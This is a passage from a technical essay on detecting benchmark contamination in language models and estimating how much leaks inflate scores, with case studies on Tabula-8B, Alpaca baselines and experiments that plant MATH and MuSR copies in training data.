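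The probes' accuracy can change with depth even when the model has memorised nothing. To estimate this effect, Braun splits a group of unseen items in two, trains probes to separate the halves, and subtracts the result from the original measurement. Shuffling the labels that mark items as suspect or unseen then gives a p-value.

The procedure found no sign of training in four comparisons between text that the Pythia open research models had trained on about once and similar unseen text. Braun then applied it to two models from Oren and colleagues that had trained on 1,000 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, one with 7 copies of each question and the other with 50. One of the four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the model trained on 7 copies, and 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. The correction also depended heavily on how the unseen items happened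 to be split. Accounting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reached no verdict.

For PIQA with 50 copies, the order test had given a p-value of practically zero. The probe therefore missed a leak that a test with much less access to the model easily detected.

Probing also requires unseen items that closely resemble the benchmark, and most benchmarks have none. For the labour dataset, these would have to be records of other women from the same survey, since all 753 of the dataset's records are in T4.

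### When the search and the test disagree

If a search finds a benchmark record in the corpus, the match is still valid when a test on the model finds nothing. Training may have skipped the document, as could have happened with the labour table in T4, or the model may have seen it too rarely to remember it. The negative result is evidence against memorisation only if the test could have detected a leak of that size. For a benchmark that appears once in the corpus, a negative result from the order test provides almost no such evidence.

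If the search finds nothing but a test suggests that the model memorized the benchmark, either the search missed a leak or the test gave a false alarm. Running the same test on a model that cannot have seen the benchmark, as Oren and colleagues did with BioMedLM, helps tell which. If that model gives the same result, the test is at fault. If it doesn't, the evaluator can search the corpus again for whatever the original model reproduced, such as a survey weight, which makes an excellent search pattern.

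An evaluator could also give the same completion test to Llama 3-8B, the model Tabula-8B started from. If both models can complete a row that contains unpredictable numbers, Llama 3 probably learned the row before the training on T4, and the source may not be in T4. If only Tabula-8B can complete it, the row is probably in T4 and the search missed it.

Even two negative results do not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" along with the method and the evaluator's access.

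After a corpus search finds nothing, a negative result from a model test adds more if the two methods miss different leaks. If the probability of a leak is still 17% after the search, a negative result from a model test that detects half of all leaks would lower it to 9%, provided that the two methods miss leaks independently. But a search for shared wording and a completion test both work best on exact copies, so the second result adds much less for reworded questions.

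## Linking a match in the corpus to a benchmark score

A corpus search can show how much of a benchmark leaked, but not how much the leak raised the score. If a share *c* of the items leaked, the inflation is

*c*(*b* − *a*)

where *b* is the model's accuracy on the leaked items and *a* is the accuracy it would have had on the same items without the leak. A search estimates only *c*. An ordinary evaluation gives *b*, but *a* describes a model that nobody trained, so an evaluator has to estimate it from some comparison.

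The two accuracies can be equal even if every item leaked, because the training run may not have included the leaked records, the model may have forgotten them, or the items may be so easy that the leak made no difference.

### Leaked items that are easy anyway

One way to judge how easy a table is without a leak is to give the task to a method that has never seen the corpus. Gardner and colleagues compared Tabula-8B with XGBoost, a standard program that builds many small decision trees. It learns only from the solved rows it receives, so nothing in T4 can have helped it. These are the percentages of correct answers on five datasets with matches or task leakage in T4:

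| Dataset | Tabula-8B, no solved rows | Tabula-8B, 4 solved rows | XGBoost, 4 solved rows | XGBoost, 32 solved rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labour | 89.1 | 99.2 | 50.8 | 98.6 |
| Bitcoin, 2014–2023 | 100 | 99.2 | 24.7 | 89.9 |
| Tesla, 2010–2020 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 24.4 | 90.7 |
| Pokémon | 97.7 | 98.4 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Peloton | 98.4 | 99.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |

All the labour records are in T4, but XGBoost needed only 32 of them to label 98.6% of the rest correctly. The rule is easy to learn because the inputs include the hours each woman worked. Tabula-8B may have learned it the same way. It got 14 of 128 test rows wrong without solved examples, and four examples removed nearly all of these errors. A model that had memorised the labels should not need examples, although they could help it recognise the table.

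In the Pokémon and Peloton tables, by contrast, other rows are little help in predicting a creature's type or the weekday of a date, so XGBoost did badly even with 32 of them. Tabula-8B must have used knowledge from outside those rows, though not necessarily from T4.

### Comparing flagged with unflagged items

The easiest way to look for inflated scores is to compare a model's scores on benchmark items that a search flagged with its scores on the rest. Gardner and colleagues did this with the tables flagged by their column-name search. They found no clear sign that leaks had raised Tabula-8B's accuracy, which was higher on the unflagged tables.

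So did every other model they tested, including XGBoost. This suggests that the flagged tables are harder, which could hide a benefit from leaks. To correct for difficulty, an evaluator can compare Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost in the two groups:

(Tabula-8B − XGBoost on flagged tables) − (Tabula-8B − XGBoost on unflagged tables)

A larger lead on the flagged tables would suggest inflation. Gardner and colleagues found a larger lead on the unflagged tables, which is some evidence against a large average effect.

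However, the correction works only if the flagged tables are harder by the same amount for both methods. The search tends to flag tables with generic column names, which Tabula-8B reads and XGBoost ignores. When Gardner and colleagues replaced UniPredict's column names with "X1", "X2" and so on, Tabula-8B lost 3 to 5 percentage points when given 16 solved rows. Generic names could therefore reduce its lead over XGBoost on flagged tables by a few points and cancel out a similar gain from leaks.

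Errors in the flags also make any effect look smaller. If a share *q*₁ of the flagged tables and a share *q*₂ of the unflagged tables really leaked, and a leak raises accuracy by *d* points, the difference between the groups is

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *d*

In a hypothetical example, if 40% of flagged tables and 20% of unflagged tables leaked, and a leak added 10 points to accuracy, the two groups would differ by only two points. If training used only half of the leaked tables, the difference would fall to one point. Accuracy varies so much from table to table that chance could easily produce a difference this small between 102 flagged and 227 unflagged tables.

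Gardner and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of possible matches for each benchmark table and again found no clear relationship. But that number partly reflects how common the column names are.

They suggest several reasons why real leaks might have had little effect. Tabula-8B trained on only part of T4, deduplication prevented it from seeing identical tables twice, and fine-tuning may cause less memorisation than pretraining. These reasons are plausible, but the comparison can't distinguish a leak that had no effect from one that inaccurate flags failed to reveal.

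### Comparing with a model that lacked the data

Another approach is to estimate *a* with a similar model that never trained on the suspect corpus. Gorla and Puduppully used Alpaca for this, since it also started from Llama 3-8B but never trained on tables. These are the averages on UniPredict's 119 classification datasets, where the answer is a category:

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from always giving the most common answer |
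|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 points |

Without any training on tables, Alpaca gained about 11 of the 15.9 points that separate Llama 3 from Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that following instructions accounts for 69% of the improvement and training on tables for 31%. They also point out that Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but always giving the most common answer would reach about 90% of that accuracy.

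Contamination explains only a small part of the remaining gap. When Gorla and Puduppully excluded five datasets (the labour data, Peloton, two Pokémon datasets and Udemy), Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca fell from 4.9 to 4.1 points. They write that eight of the ten datasets that contribute most to the lead show contamination, but this can't be true of the classification datasets, because they document contamination in only four of those. The eight-of-ten figure probably refers to the ten datasets with the highest accuracy.

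Some of Tabula-8B's largest leads over Alpaca are on datasets with no reported search of the corpus. On one table of Indian Premier League cricket matches, Tabula-8B got 93.9% right and Alpaca 59.3%. On a table of Pakistani academics, the scores were 64.9% and 28.1%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.0%. The lead on that table may only show that Tabula-8B was better at recognising a common answer.

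The comparison measures the effect of T4 as a whole, which could have taught Tabula-8B the question format and general skills with tables as well as leaked answers. The training methods also differed, since Gardner and colleagues updated all of Tabula-8B's weights, while Gorla and Puduppully trained a small set of added weights for Alpaca.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *HRM-Text* that such differences can matter a great deal even when the data is the same. They trained several billion-parameter models on one collection of instructions and responses, with about the same amount of computation for each. A standard design that learned to predict all the text scored 40.6% on MMLU and 48.4% on GSM8K. Their new design, which learned to predict only the responses, scored 60.7% and 84.5%. Both models were trained on the same collection, including any leaked questions, so a difference in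 leakage cannot explain the gap.

### Alpaca+Q and the financial datasets

Alpaca did much worse than Tabula-8B on UniPredict's quartile tasks, in which the model chooses which of four ranges contains a number. To find out whether Alpaca was just unfamiliar with the format, Gorla and Puduppully trained Alpaca+Q, the version with 10,000 extra range questions, and tested it on 26 datasets it had not trained on. On average, Alpaca scored 5.6 points higher than always giving the most common answer would, Alpaca+Q scored 25.8 points higher, and Tabula-8B scored 34.0 points higher. Practice with the format thus closed about 71% of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B.

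Gorla and Puduppully then split the 26 datasets by subject:

| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B, points above the most common answer | Alpaca+Q, points above the most common answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Everything else | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |

The paper found leaked price records in T4, so it attributes the remaining gap to contamination. It argues that if training on tables had taught Tabula-8B a general skill, the model should also lead on the other 14 datasets.

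But the split is by subject, not by confirmed contamination, and they report matching records for only five of the financial datasets. The samples are also small. Individual gaps among the 14 range from about 9 points in favour of Alpaca+Q to 13 points in favour of Tabula-8B, so the true average could be nearly four points either way. Neither model did much better than the most common answer on these datasets, so a difference in skill would have been hard to detect.

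The control, Alpaca+Q, was probably contaminated too. One of the 26 test datasets contains medical insurance prices, and the reported averages are consistent only if it is counted among the 12 financial datasets. Four of the 20 datasets used to train Alpaca+Q are also about insurance costs, and their names and similar scores suggest that they are copies of the same data. On the test dataset, Alpaca got 32.4% right, Alpaca+Q 83.4% and Tabula-8B 65.9%. Without this dataset, Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca+Q on the financial datasets would rise from 17.9 to about 21 points.

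### The price shortcut

Something other than memorised prices could also explain that gap, because the inputs of the price tables include the adjusted closing price. The adjusted price differs from the closing price only because of share splits and dividends, so for Bitcoin the two are always the same.

On May 27, 2019, for example, the adjusted closing price of Bitcoin was 8,805.78. The four ranges in the question are below 764.11, 764.11 to 7,697.92, 7,697.92 to 20,297.03, and above 20,297.03. A program that compared the adjusted price with the ranges would get every Bitcoin question right. Even without the adjusted price column, the day's opening, high and low prices would usually be enough to identify the right range.

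This also explains why XGBoost got only about 90% right on these tables. It had to work out the range limits from 32 solved rows, while the language models could read them in the question.

Both models could use the shortcut, but Alpaca+Q often didn't. Gorla and Puduppully report that it got 82.9% right on this Bitcoin dataset, compared with 99.1% for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B may have had more practice in comparing numbers. When a T4 table had both categorical and numeric columns that could serve as the answer, Gardner and colleagues' program chose a numeric column 10% of the time and divided its values into ranges. If that happened for a tenth of the 24 million rows used in training, Tabula-8B was trained on about 2.4 million such questions, compared with 10,000 for Alpaca+Q.

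More practice would also explain why Tabula-8B leads on prices but not on the other 14 datasets, because comparing numbers accurately helps most when an input nearly equals the answer. The split by subject therefore can't show whether the lead came from leaked records or from better use of the shortcut. Gorla and Puduppully accept that both may have contributed to the near-perfect scores.

To help separate memorisation from the shortcut, an evaluator could multiply every price and every range limit by 1.37 and run the evaluation again. This would make memorised prices useless without affecting the shortcut. If Tabula-8B still scored 99%, it could reach that score without the leaked records.

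### Planting copies of a benchmark

Researchers can control contamination by training otherwise identical models with and without benchmark items in their training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models on educational web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, far fewer than Tabula-8B's 8 billion.

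Up to ten copies had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply at about 100 copies, and with the most copies the models got nearly everything right. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

These numbers are hard to apply to other models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, 2% would be over 300,000 copies. If the number of copies matters more than their share of the training data, far fewer would be enough.

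The share of the training text made up of benchmark copies seems to matter. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models up to 16 times as much training text without adding more copies, the advantage from heavy contamination shrank. Later training can also erase some of the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems made the test solutions more predictable to models trained on fewer than ten copies of them, but less predictable to models trained on more than ten. The researchers think the heavily contaminated models were forgetting memorised solutions faster than they were learning mathematics.

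A leak can leave a trace in the model well before it affects the score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the correct solutions, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *kC*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *k* and *α* are constants, and *E* is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. Without contamination, *E* was 3.594. Almost every contaminated model had a lower loss than this, even with a single copy of the test set. That limit is an extrapolation from small models, so it may not hold for large ones, but the contrast with accuracy is still informative. A test based on a model's probabilities could correctly detect a leak that did nothing to the score.

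Accuracy requires more copies because the model has to write out a whole solution. If it gives each memorised token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Real models can do better because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. With enough copies, the token probabilities rise so quickly that models can reproduce even very long solutions in full.

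The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by a factor of up to 40. The same leak can therefore inflate a score greatly under one evaluation setting and hardly at all under another. Answers in tabular tasks are often only a few tokens long, so a model may need fewer copies to recall them.

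Schaeffer and colleagues also tested reworded problems and problems with changed numbers. The 344-million-parameter model solved at most two of the 5,000, however many copies its training data contained, and the model trained without any copies did equally badly. The gains from training on copies came entirely from memorised text, but models this small can hardly do any mathematics, so the result does not show whether a more capable model could learn something general from leaked solutions.

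The researchers also found that an error made a widely used evaluation program mark only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. Before they had it fixed, a model that had memorised every solution would have scored about 70%, which could have hidden much of the inflation in its score.

### Planting reworded items

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether leaked items could also help larger models with items that had not leaked. They divided each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on copies or reworded versions of one half, and then tested it on the original items from both halves:

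| Benchmark and added data | Accuracy before | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, most heavily altered versions | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, reworded versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

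On MuSR, scores on the half left out of the training data improved about as much as scores on the half included in it. Training on exact copies added more than 21 points, but an evaluator who then compared the two halves would have found a difference of 0.6 points and might have concluded that the leak had no effect. Comparing flagged with unflagged items can therefore miss the effect of a leak even when every flag is correct. The comparison would have worked much better for MBPP, where training on exact copies mostly improved scores on the copied items.

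Fine-tuning on the passages in Olmo 3's data with the most similar embeddings barely changed the MuSR score, so the gains did not come from training on more text about similar subjects. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step reasoning that accompanied the planted items, so Olmo 3 may also have learned a better way to solve this type of puzzle.

Whether the gains count as inflation depends on how far they extend. Spiesberger and colleagues call them shallow generalization if they reach other items in the benchmark but not similar benchmarks. After training on MuSR, the model did no better on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. This is weak evidence of shallow generalization, because the model scored close to chance on TrueDetective before and after. After training on reworded MBPP items, its score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of the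 MBPP gain was a real improvement in programming.

For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were reworded MuSR items. This gave four duplicates for each of the 125 items in one half, matching their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. They compared each model with a version trained on 10,000 clean examples. After ten passes through the data, the models with duplicates led by:

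| Model | Lead on the half with duplicates | Lead on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

A leak at this rate can clearly affect scores, but "natural" overstates how realistic the rate is. The estimate comes from MBPP rather than MuSR, for which the search found no duplicates. Every item in the half also had four duplicates, so duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Over ten passes, the model was trained on 40 examples related to each item.

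The result for Olmo 3 is less reliable than those for the two Qwen models. After five passes, the versions with and without duplicates did equally well on the other half. Much of the later gap appeared because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models improved with training even without duplicates, so their results are better evidence that duplicates raised the score.

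### The cost of a causal estimate

Only experiments that add or remove contamination while keeping everything else the same can show that it caused a change in the score. These experiments can take little compute. Each of the realistic MuSR runs took five to eight hours on a single high-end chip. Planting benchmark items shows how a chosen amount of contamination affects a particular model, but measuring how much of an existing model's score came from leaks requires removing the leaked items and training the model again.

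Retraining Tabula-8B without some of the leaked datasets would be feasible. Gardner and colleagues trained it in about six days on eight GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours, and released the code and the corpus, T4. An evaluator could take the benchmark datasets with confirmed leaks, delete a random half of them from T4, retrain the model, and compare the change in accuracy on the deleted datasets with the change on the others. Random selection would make the two groups equally difficult on average, unlike the groups defined by the column-name flags. With only a few confirmed leaks, though, the evaluator would need to retrain several models, each with a different random half removed, to separate a small effect from chance.

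Retraining also depends on the quality of the search. If the evaluator deletes one copy of the Bitcoin prices and misses three others, the new model can still learn from those, and the experiment will underestimate the effect of the leak. Removing the copies from T4 doesn't remove any in Llama 3's pretraining data, so the result would measure only what T4 added.

Retraining the largest models is too expensive to be a routine check, and outsiders rarely have the data to attempt it. Comparisons with other models and between groups of items are cheaper, but they can only suggest that contamination raised a score. Planting contamination in smaller models can show whether the suspected effect is plausible, as long as the copies, the training stage and the type of question resemble the real case.
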